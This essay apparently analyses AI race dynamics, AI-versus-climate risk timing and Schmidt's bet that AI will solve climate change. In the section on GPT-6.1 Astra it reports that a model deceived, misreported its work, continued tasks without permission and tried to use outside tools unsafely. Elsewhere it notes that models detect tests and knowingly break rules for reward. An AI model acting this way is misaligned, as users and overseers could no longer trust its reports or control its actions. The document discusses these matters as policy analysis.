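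The surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. Teams are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, because a team that can't tell whether the contest is close has less reason to gamble. Following advice to find out exactly how far China has got would therefore let the leader relax if its lead were wide, but tempt it to hurry if the lead were narrow.

The percentages depend on strong assumptions, so they should not be read as forecasts. In the model, there is a single prize, and nobody can catch up after it is won. Precautions, including safety research, always slow a team down and never protect other teams. The teams cannot make agreements, and no government regulates them. These assumptions may overstate the risk. But the teams also know exactly how much risk they are taking, which real developers don't, and a team that underestimates the danger will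 cut more corners than the model predicts.

People may not behave like the teams in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a racing game in pairs. Choosing "Safe" moved a player forward one step. Choosing "Unsafe" moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. For players who always chose Unsafe, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

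The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, but players facing 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%. Players' general attitude to risk made no clear difference either. But in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, players were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had done so, and more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent chose Safe. The effect of falling behind, which the paper's title refers to, is less certain because it was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In the game, a setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

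### When the winner shares the loss

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks the comparison with an arms race is wrong for this last reason. Grace wrote in Time in May 2023 that one side in a classic arms race could, at least in theory, get ahead and win, but in AI the winner may be the AI itself. Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person sprints, reasoning that someone else might sprint too and would be less careful, and the ice breaks under all of them.

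*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes racing, which many people building AI are obviously doing, from a race, which is a situation where going fast is in a participant's interest. In its analogy, several cities are dragging wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that its enemies will get one first, and nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities do this is a poor reason to join them. By this standard, a company or a country can race to build AI and still be making a mistake, even from a selfish point of view.

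Grace is closer to *Racing to the Precipice* than this suggests, because in that model too a disaster is equally bad for every team. They differ mainly over how much worse it is to lose than to win. Suppose a team can be sure of winning if it rushes, at a safety level of *s*, and that otherwise a rival will win at a safety level of *r*. With the model's payoffs, rushing is better only if *s* is greater than *r* × (1 − *e*), where 1 − *e* is the value of the rival's success as a fraction of the value of the team's own. Suppose the rival's safety level is 80% and the rushing team's is 60%. If the rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, the threshold for *s* is zero, and the team should rush. If the rival's success would be 90% as good as the team's own, the threshold is 72%, and the team should hold back.

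Much therefore depends on enmity, which varies from person to person. Grace points out that it may hardly matter to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it matters a lot to the two companies' researchers and investors. The people who set the pace therefore have more reason to take risks than the others who would share the consequences. Officials can feel similar enmity towards rival countries. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that the Cold War attitude "Better dead than Red" could return, and that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seems worse.

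### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers. The simplest is that it might lose, since at most one side can win. A country with a lead over a rival that is barely competing has a lot to lose by persuading that rival to compete harder.

The second danger is war. Faster military AI leaves less time to think in a crisis, and a state that is losing ground may be tempted to let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A state might also attack to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about how likely war is. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and see no reason to fight over it, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power's data centres over something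 that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and an obvious intelligence explosion might frighten a government just as badly. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a place where war could start.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) mainly argues that the assumptions behind racing also make a race extremely dangerous. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. If both assumptions are true, the paper argues, a rival would act to prevent its defeat. Convincing evidence that superintelligence was near would therefore strengthen both the motive to race and the rival's motive to attack.

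Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a dissenting essay by Sarah Kreps, who argues that building AGI faster could make the world more stable. She reasons that it is unclear who has what in the period before AGI, so shortening that period would make it safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that unbridled competition invites disaster. Kreps's argument holds only if the world is calmer after AGI than before it. If AGI soon leads to much stronger systems, governments will be just as uncertain about those.

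The third danger, loss of control, has no precedent in earlier arms races. Training rewards an AI system for what it does, but developers mostly can't see why it does it. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in a test, and recent models can often tell when they are being tested. Some also knowingly break rules to earn a reward. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of a hacking incident in the summer of 2026 that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A race leaves less time, staff and money to solve these problems.

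The least cautious developer may also determine how much risk everyone else faces. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. This does not show that disaster is likely. Rendall and colleagues also quote Rose Hadshar, who concluded in a 2023 review of the evidence that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

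### Dropping rules in order to win

A government that believes it is in an AI race will be tempted to remove whatever slows its own companies, starting with regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and makes a three-part argument that it does not deliver the security it promises.

Leads in AI don't last. By one measure, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A country that gives up its safety rules for such a lead soon loses the lead and is still without the rules.

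The second is that rules often slow development only slightly, or even help it. Clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and Abiri credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. This is the weakest part, because much of the research behind it concerns pollution rather than software, and a rule that requires three months of testing does delay a release by three months. The claim is more convincing for rules that barely affect developers, such as a duty on companies that synthesise DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

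The third is that deregulation makes a country less safe. In the near term, Abiri expects it to leave people open to cyberattacks and AI-generated misinformation. Later it would let small groups get help with biological weapons, and eventually it would lead countries to deploy AGI they cannot control. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the related argument that technologists compare AI with nuclear weapons, then use the arms race as an excuse to discard the safety thresholds established in the nuclear age.

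Abiri's argument relies on how fast AI spreads, but that speed also limits what one country's rules can do. If Americans can download an untested Chinese model, strict testing of American models won't protect them from it. But screening DNA orders protects them whichever model a terrorist has used. Abiri's argument works best for rules that guard the places where AI could do damage, and less well for rules on the models themselves, unless other countries adopt those rules too.

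### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out the case for it as a table of payoffs, then revise the table twice. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Outcome for one country | As advocates of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After also doubting that a lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
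| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the advocates' version, the race is a prisoner's dilemma: each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that after their revisions racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking they are right, but in the last column of the table the payoff from racing is still never lower than the payoff from holding back. The two are equal if the rival holds back, and if the rival races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. A nervous government could look at this table and decide to race.

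Their conclusion needs one of two further claims. The first is that a race in which everyone might die is worse than losing, which would push the payoff when both race below zero. They mention this possibility but leave it aside. The second, on which they do rely, is that a country's restraint makes its rival more likely to hold back. If we treat the numbers in the last column as real quantities and assume that racing would make the rival certain to race, restraint is the better choice as long as it gives more than a one-in-three chance that the rival holds back too. Katzke and Futerman go further and call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side likes mutual restraint best and races only because it doesn't trust the other. Inspections and visible restraint can solve such a dilemma.

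Advocates of racing can still make three good points. The first is that a rival's victory would be far worse than one's own. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable, but reply that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home, and that a system nobody controls is equally dangerous whoever built it. The point would hold if the first country to arrive could dominate the rest for good, could control its own AI, and had institutions that could keep its leaders in check. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* accepts a version of the point, arguing that if developers who care about alignment learned how to achieve it, everyone should want them to win. But nobody knew how when that essay appeared in 2023, and alignment methods are still imperfect.

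They can also say that a lead gives time for safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* gives this some support, because in its model a leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe and still win. But racing helps only if it widens the lead rather than speeding up both sides, which is difficult when ideas spread within months. The leader must also be willing to stop. Tests can show that a developer is about to build something it can't handle, but as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, this is of little use to a developer that can't risk pausing. And if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to work on each generation of models.

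Advocates of racing answer that newer models are better for studying alignment and can do some of the research themselves. That is probably true, but a company under pressure has a strong incentive to use those models for capabilities research instead. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence, reportedly broke the promise, and disbanded the team in 2024. The case for racing to gain a lead would be much stronger if the lead were years long, if the leader could protect its models from theft, and if it had bound itself in advance to spend the time on safety.

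The remaining argument is that restraint by one side changes little, because the other will carry on and the world will face the danger anyway. This would hold if the rival were certain to race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider that case unrealistic and decline to say what a country should do in it. China's behaviour so far gives some support to their view that the case is unrealistic. Players in the racing experiment also responded to each other's caution, though governments may not behave like volunteers in a laboratory.

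Even against a determined rival, one side can make the race less dangerous. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share alignment methods for the same reason, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The comparison is imperfect because an alignment method that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful, while a lock on a warhead doesn't make the warhead more powerful. Sharing alignment methods may therefore help the rival catch up.

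A rival's behavior also depends on how far behind it is. In the formal model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is well behind, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile country that is close behind will cut corners on safety for a chance at an advantage, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up. Keeping a very hostile rival slightly behind may therefore be the worst policy.

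### OpenAI holds back a model

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. *OpenAI Reportedly Cancels the Release of Its AI Model GPT-6.1 Astra* (Yang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without the user's permission and in some cases tried to use outside tools even when this was unsafe. OpenAI made the decision just before its annual developer conference, where it usually presents new products.

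*Racing to the Precipice* predicts that the leader of a race will cut its safety furthest when its rivals are close and everyone can see how they compare. OpenAI had close rivals, and everyone could compare their published AI models, so the paper would not lead anyone to expect this decision. It shows that a company under heavy competition can still act on a bad test result.

OpenAI's reasons for doing so are less clear, because several of the model's assumptions failed at once and one decision can't show which of these failures mattered most. Safety didn't conflict with sales, since few customers want an assistant that claims to have finished work it hasn't done. OpenAI also lost little by waiting. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and an October launch by one company would not have shut out the others. Its rivals were discussing restraint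 as well. Amodei had called that month for the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had agreed.

OpenAI also cancelled a release rather than its research. A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it to help build the next one, and in an intelligence explosion that internal use would be what mattered. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and whose faults only the safety team could see, at a time when a delay might permanently give a rival the lead.

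## Comparing AI and climate collapse by which comes first

People who compare AI with climate change usually treat the dates of both dangers as given and ask which comes first. But the date for AI depends partly on companies' choices. OpenAI, for example, could hold back a model, and its rivals could respond. The forum essay *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* makes the comparison more carefully than most. Its advice is moderate and partly right, but depends more on judgements about how bad each danger would be than on the dates in its chart.

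### The essay's timeline

The essay seems to date from late 2025, because its AGI forecast matches the one shown at the end of that October on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions into a community forecast. The author begins with UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who in 2018 called climate change the defining issue of our time. The author writes that this was reasonable then, but that AI is now at least as dangerous and will probably arrive much faster.

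A chart supports the second claim. The bottom shows the forecast for the first publicly announced AGI, with a median of 2033, a one-in-four chance of it coming before 2028 and a one-in-four chance of it coming after 2045. The top shows the earliest dates at which people might feel the effects of several climate tipping points. The author deliberately chose early dates from the scientific literature, which makes climate change more likely to come first in the comparison, but the median date for AGI is still earlier.

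The most important of these tipping points is the collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm water north and keeps Europe mild. The chart shows the collapse starting in 2037 at the earliest, and marks that date as speculative. The author expects failed crops, frozen gas lines and mass relocation, spread over decades. Dieback of the Amazon would be slower still. The forest makes much of its own rain, so clearing part of it dries out the rest, which then burns more easily and may turn into grassland over as much as a century. The West Antarctic ice sheet might pass its tipping point early but would take a very long time to melt. The loss of coral reefs would hurt the many people who depend on them, but the author doesn't think it would end civilisation.

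The author's greatest climate fear is termination shock. A government could cool the Earth cheaply by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, as volcanic eruptions do. If countries kept emitting carbon dioxide and a war or pandemic then stopped the programme, the warming that the particles had masked would return quickly. This would do little damage if the programme had run for two years, but could be devastating after thirty. The author concludes that the worst climate disasters are decades away and that AGI will probably arrive sooner.

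The essay's advice for people who work on climate change includes promoting plant-based diets, reducing air pollution and sharing their experience of international negotiation with people who work on AI safety. The author admits that AGI may come late, that governments may hold it back, or that it may not be powerful enough to change much.

### When AGI might arrive

Early in 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the question behind the chart, was April 2030. By October it was June 2033. In the second half of 2026 it was November 2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036. An updated chart would support the essay's ordering more strongly, since even October 2036 comes before the earliest date for the Atlantic. But the median moved three years later and then most of the way back within about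 eighteen months, so it is a poor basis for fine distinctions.

The definition of AGI makes an even bigger difference. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several forecasts. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a human would cost. Its median forecast is 2050, thirteen years after the chart's earliest date for the Atlantic.

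LEAP's date may be too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the past eighteen months of progress and finds that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies expected too little. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. However, most forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic growth and employment by now, so AI can exceed forecasts in mathematics without yet changing most of the economy.

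### When a harm is locked in, begins and is worst

The chart shows each danger as a single bar, but a harm has at least three dates: lock-in, after which nobody can prevent it; onset, when people begin to feel it; and the peak, when it is worst. The gaps between these dates vary widely.

| Harm | Lock-in | Onset | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMOC shutdown | When the circulation tips, possibly this century | When the weaker current begins to change the weather | Perhaps a century after tipping |
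| Loss of West Antarctic ice | Possibly within decades | Gradual sea-level rise | Centuries later |
| Loss of warm-water reefs | Roughly now | Already under way | Around mid-century |
| Termination shock | After many years of masked warming | When the programme stops | Soon afterwards |
| Loss of control over AI | When developers can no longer correct or stop a system | Unknown | Unknown, but possibly soon after onset |

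For AI, the bar on the chart shows when someone might announce a capability, not any of these dates, and the harm could come earlier, later or never. Metaculus forecasters also expect a weaker form of AGI in September 2027, and their median for the time from there to superintelligence is 28 months. Medians can't strictly be added, but together these suggest superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the AGI on the chart. This odd result may arise because the stronger AGI has to assemble a model car, and a system could be very dangerous without that manual skill.

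Keating's *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards 'collapse'?* explains that the date of an AMOC collapse is also ambiguous. Some scientists use "collapse" for the moment the AMOC tips, and others use it for the weak state it reaches perhaps a hundred years later. One 2025 study found that collapse could begin as early as 2063 with medium emissions, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has medium confidence that there will be no abrupt collapse before 2100. Both could be right, because the study dates the start of a slow collapse and the IPCC's statement is about an abrupt one.

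*Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse* (Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues, 2025) examines simulations that run to 2300 or 2500, whereas most stop at 2100. In every run in which the AMOC shut down, the winter mixing that carries surface water into the deep North Atlantic collapsed around the middle of this century, and the shutdown followed after 2100. According to PIK, the Potsdam climate institute, the currents in these models take 50 to 100 years to wind down after tipping. A chart that shows only when the danger peaks would therefore place it in the next century, although the last chance to prevent it might come within a few decades.

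Every extended run in which the AMOC had fallen below 10 sverdrups by 2100 later ended in a shutdown. (A sverdrup is a million cubic metres of water a second, and the AMOC's strength today is about 17.) Drijfhout and colleagues applied this rule to the models that stop at 2100 and found that 70% of all models were heading for a shutdown with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. These are shares of models, not probabilities for the real ocean. climatetippingpoints.info's *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* (2026) describes a similar confusion. A study projected that the AMOC would weaken by 51% by 2100, and Channel 4 News reported this as a greater than 50% *chance* of a catastrophic slowdown.

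The chart's starting date of 2037 is also the earliest year in the range given by a widely reported 2023 study, which looked for warning signs in sea surface temperatures. Oceanographers have little faith in this method. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 experts who met in June 2026 to discuss the AMOC broadly agreed that it will weaken and that statistical warning signs are not yet reliable enough to use on the real ocean. They disagreed about whether realistic emissions could make it tip at all. So nobody can yet give a trustworthy date for AMOC collapse, the most important climate event on the chart.

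### Why coming first is not enough

Even if AGI comes before the worst climate harms, it doesn't follow that AI deserves priority. Global Tipping Points (2025) reports that warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their tipping point, at 1.4°C of warming. Nearly a billion people depend on reefs for their livelihoods, according to Science News' *Coral collapse signals Earth’s first climate tipping point*. One climate tipping point has therefore come before AGI, but few people would conclude that reefs matter more than AI. The essay doesn't either, because losing reefs would not destroy civilisation, which is a judgement about severity.

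The argument that AI deserves priority because it comes first needs four more premises. The harm from AI must be likely enough and severe enough to outweigh the alternatives, extra effort must be able to reduce it, and the work must need to start soon. How soon depends on the lead time, which is the time between an action and the protection it gives. The date of a harm matters mainly because it affects when work must start: the latest useful time to act is that date minus the lead time.

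Which comes first does also affect the value of climate work. Work to prevent a climate disaster in 2060 is pointless if AI has killed everyone by then, and unnecessary if AI has made the disaster easy to prevent. Suppose the first has a 10% chance of happening and the second 40%. The climate work then matters in the remaining 50% of cases, so its expected value is halved. That is a good reason to move some effort towards AI or towards climate measures that take effect sooner. But climate work that looked three times as valuable as the best AI project before this correction is still one and a half times as valuable after it.

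### A harm in 2060 and a harm in 2035

The order in which harms will arrive can be a misleading guide to which needs action first. For example, a harm that will occur in 2060 might be preventable only before 2030, while one that will occur in 2035 might still be preventable in 2033.

| | Harm in 2060 | Harm in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Last chance to act | Just before 2030 | 2033 |
| Lead time | 30 years | 2 years |
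| Time left at the start of 2027 | 3 years | At least 6 years |

Suppose the two harms are equally likely and equally bad, and a single team needs three years to prevent either. If the team starts with the harm in 2060, it prevents that one by the end of 2029 and the other by the end of 2032. If it starts with the harm that comes first, it prevents that one by the end of 2029 but misses its chance to prevent the harm in 2060. The team should therefore rank the harms by the deadline for acting on each.

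Ozone depletion is a real case of a problem with a long lead time. *Governing the Unprecedented* praises governments for negotiating the 1987 Montreal Protocol within two years. The protocol limited the chemicals that destroy ozone. Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues later simulated a world without these limits, and about two thirds of its ozone was gone by 2065. The chemicals stay in the air for decades, so acting in the 2050s would have been much too late.

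Climate change resembles the harm in 2060 in some ways, because power stations run for decades and carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. But AI may not resemble the harm in 2035. Amodei estimates that the "brain scan" for AI models would not be ready before 2030, and the median forecast for AGI is now November 2030. If safety depends on such a scan, there is hardly any time to spare. Someone who puts AI first can therefore accept the example and reply that AI safety also has a long lead time, with an earlier deadline. This is a better argument than the one from arrival dates, but it needs evidence about how long safety research takes.

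Preventing a harm in 2060 also may not require action before 2030, since powerful AI might find a remedy later. The essay mentions this hope but also warns that AI-driven growth could lock in tipping points that later technology can't reverse.

### How each danger changes the other

AI and climate change each affect how soon and how badly the other does harm, so they are not separate runners in a race. The essay points out that even if data centres ran entirely on clean electricity, an AI boom would make people richer, and richer people eat more meat, fly more and buy more goods. Felippa Amanta and Charlie Wilson similarly say in the Environmental Change Institute's *ECI researchers reveal hidden climate risks* that AI can raise climate risks by changing how people behave as well as by using energy. AI may also speed up progress in batteries and carbon removal, so it could raise or lower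 emissions overall.

The rate of emissions may matter as well as the total. *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (SciTechDaily, 2026) describes two runs of a climate model by researchers at Utrecht University. In one run, carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, and the AMOC remained stable even at 5°C of warming. In the other, it rose by 2.5 parts per million a year, roughly today's rate, and the AMOC collapsed at around 2°C. The study's abstract, quoted in Sinclair's *For Atlantic Circulation, a Faster Path to Slower Warming is Critical* (2026), suggests that a fixed temperature threshold for collapse (currently estimated at 4°C, with a range from 1.4°C to 8°C) may not be meaningful. If this result from one model holds up, a burst of emissions during an AI boom might tip the AMOC even if AI later brought emissions down. The arrival of AGI would then change the climate dates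 on the chart.

Climate shocks could also make AI more dangerous. The essay compares an AMOC collapse to Brexit, which absorbed much of the British state's capacity, except that a collapse would affect a whole continent for decades. Crops might fail or insurance markets collapse just as governments were racing to build the best AI, and diplomats busy with food shortages would have less time to negotiate AI agreements. With AGI expected around 2030, an AMOC collapse is unlikely to come soon enough to have this effect, but heatwaves and failed harvests could, which is another reason to spend on adaptation now.

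This danger is easy to exaggerate because it depends on a long chain of events. A climate shock must come at the wrong time, it must destabilise politics, the instability must wreck an agreement on AI, and the loss of that agreement must lead to a disaster that would not otherwise have happened. If each step has a 30% chance, given the ones before it, the whole chain has a chance of about 0.8%. But there are many such chains, and their chances add up. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that people who rank risks by calculation may neglect long causal chains because they are hard to model. In their example, human rights violations erode democracy, which causes coordination to fail and leaves societies unable to deal with existential threats.

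### Ranking AI above climate change

The best-known figures for ranking AI above climate change come from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human values and about 1 in 1,000 from climate change. Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure is three times too high and the climate figure three times too low, the chances become 1 in 30 and 3 in 1,000, and AI is still about eleven times as likely to cause such a catastrophe. This argument doesn't depend on a race, since both estimates cover the same century regardless of which catastrophe would come first.

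People often misuse these figures by confusing extinction with collapse. A comment on *Climate change problem profile* points out that humanity could be "doomed" without direct extinction. But a collapse from which humanity eventually recovers is not an existential catastrophe. Keating describes research in which an AMOC shutdown brings cold spells close to −20°C in London and −48°C in Oslo, and an earlier study in which most arable farming in Britain ends. Shifting monsoons could affect regions where more than half the world's people live. All this could happen without adding to Ord's 1 in 1,000 if civilisation recovered. The figure is therefore evidence that climate change is unlikely to end humanity's prospects, but not that it is unlikely to cause a collapse.

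The essay blurs the same distinction. Its author dismisses the danger from coral loss because it would cause neither extinction nor civilisational collapse, and calls termination shock the most likely way for climate change to cause a collapse. For AGI, the author says only that it might be "really dangerous". If that means extinction, the essay is comparing extinction from AI with collapse from climate change, and the ranking depends on how much worse extinction is. The phrase "AMOC collapse" adds to the confusion because it refers to the collapse of an ocean current, not a society.

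Estimates of the danger from AI also vary widely. On Metaculus, 168 forecasters put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%. Ord's estimate covers a longer period and more kinds of catastrophe, so the two don't directly conflict. The Metaculus figure may also be too low, because forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. But anyone who relies on Metaculus for the date of AGI should also consider its extinction forecast.

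In May 2023, just after leaving Google, the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters that AI might turn out to be more urgent than climate change, though he insisted that climate change was a huge risk too. He argued that everyone knows the basic remedy for climate change, which is to stop burning carbon, but that it was not at all clear what to do about AI. This is a good argument for starting safety research early, because nobody knows how long it will take, but a weaker one for expecting money spent on AI safety to buy much protection.

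### Adjusting climate research to AI

*Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks*, a preprint by the essay's author, outlines three scenarios for AI development and considers how each would affect the value of near-term and long-term climate research, graduate education and collaboration with AI safety researchers. It doesn't recommend a single response. The basic idea is sensible, because a doctoral student who starts in 2027 and takes four years will graduate after the median forecast date for AGI, and by then AI may do much of the modelling the student was trained to do.

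But some long-term work can't wait for better AI. Sensors have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004, and according to one study that Keating cites, scientists will need data until at least 2033 to distinguish human influence from natural variation. Projects like this have a long lead time because the ocean changes slowly. Powerful AI might analyse the data much better than people can, but it could not recover measurements that nobody took in 2028. If AI is about to make analysis much easier, good data will become more valuable, so a research council that expects AGI soon should protect its ocean sensors and perhaps cut back on modelling.

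### The neglected extremes of climate change

Other researchers think low estimates of climate risk partly reflect a lack of research. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that scientists have paid too little attention to warming of 3°C or more and to how it might cause a global catastrophe. They define such a catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They want researchers to study famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease together, because these could make one another worse. In one scenario with high emissions and population growth, about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, up from about 30 million today.

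Most economic models project much milder damage. They typically put the cost of about 4°C of warming at 5% to 10% of world output in 2100, when the world would be several times richer than it is now. But these models mostly leave out war and mass migration, so they can't show that those risks are small. Defenders of the models reply that something has to start the wars, and that a society that loses only a few percent of its output is unlikely to fall apart. This reply has some force, but it depends on the damage being spread fairly evenly. The average global loss could be small even if several major food exporters had terrible harvests in the same year.

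Kemp and colleagues make a strong case for more research on these extremes, but they don't show that a global catastrophe is likely. Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied in the same journal that climate research already relies heavily on implausibly high emissions scenarios. *Climate Endgame* doesn't contradict Ord, because losing a quarter of humanity would be one of the worst events in history but need not be an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about extinction can accept everything in the paper and still put AI first, though the reason for doing so is weaker for someone who cares about billions of deaths whether or not humanity recovers.

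### AGI and planetary limits

Müller and Spielkamp object to treating AGI as inevitable. Once people do, they argue, making it safe becomes the most urgent question, ahead of democratic governance, corporate accountability and planetary boundaries (the limits on how far people can safely disturb the Earth's systems). They ask what happens if the fusion power that AI is supposed to deliver arrives too late, or supplies enough energy but does nothing about data centres' water use.

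They also accuse those who put extinction first of false precision. They argue that multiplying a small probability by an almost infinite number of future people makes any present harm look trivial, and that the probability itself is only an opinion collected from experts. The first objection doesn't apply to the essay, which is about the next few decades. If AI has anything like a 10% chance of killing everyone alive, we can worry about it without counting future generations. The second objection does apply, since the Metaculus median is an average of opinions about something that has never happened. But the earliest dates for the AMOC are hardly more reliable, so this is not a reason to trust the climate half of the chart over the AI half.

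AlgorithmWatch says that it takes long-term risks seriously and objects to making AGI the sole focus, so its position is closer to the essay author's than its tone suggests. Both want action on harms that people already face. They mainly disagree about whether to plan around AGI's arrival or treat it as one outcome that governments can encourage or prevent. The essay's author allows for governments slowing AI down, but readers of the chart can easily forget this because a forecast date makes AGI look inevitable. Even a government that expects AGI in 2030 must decide in 2027 whether to let a data centre build a gas power station that could run until the 2060s.

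## Deciding whether to hurry AI so that it can prevent other disasters

When a government lets a data centre build a gas power station, some people may argue that the AI it runs will eventually undo the damage. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made the best-known version of this argument at an American think tank in October 2024. An interviewer asked him whether the world could meet both AI's energy needs and its own climate goals. ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’* reports that Schmidt said the world would miss the goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it", and added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

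This is a rescue race, and the bet has three premises:

1. The world will miss its climate targets whatever happens to AI.
2. AI will supply the solution that is missing.
3. It will do so in time.

### Checking Schmidt's premises

Schmidt was right about the best-known target. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now considers it unavoidable that warming will pass 1.5°C, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). But emissions still matter after the world has missed a target. With the deepest cuts that UNEP thinks possible, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and then decline. Countries' current plans imply warming of 2.6°C, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. Every five years of emissions at today's level add about 0.1°C to the peak, so keeping emissions level until 2040 while waiting for AI would add about 0.3°C.

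The second premise is harder to check, because nobody knows what AI will invent. But the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that known uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the energy that the world's users consume, if the barriers to wider use come down. For the lower warming path, emissions have to fall by 45% by 2035, and countries' pledges would cut them by only 11% to 15%. Even if a 3% energy saving cut all greenhouse gas emissions by 3%, it would close about a tenth of that gap. AI could also raise energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035 by making economies grow faster, which might cancel the saving.

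The direct damage to the climate from data centres is modest too. They used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use 950 in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Their emissions would reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which is a lot for one industry but only 0.6% of the 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases that the world emitted in 2025.

Schmidt could reply that the IEA counted only documented uses, while he was betting on breakthroughs such as much better batteries. But according to a February 2025 Project Syndicate commentary, many of the technologies needed for net-zero emissions already exist, and conflicting political and economic interests hold them back. Schmidt himself gave a similar explanation when he blamed a lack of organisation. Still, cheaper technology can weaken political resistance, so an invention might help even where the main obstacle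 is political.

In *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus objects that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies and treats different kinds of AI as one. Generative AI uses most of the power, while smaller, specialised systems seem more likely to help the climate. Marcus also doubted that generative AI could help much when it couldn't reason reliably about simple puzzles. That doubt is harder to defend now that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, but being able to prove theorems doesn't enable AI to make a town accept a power line.

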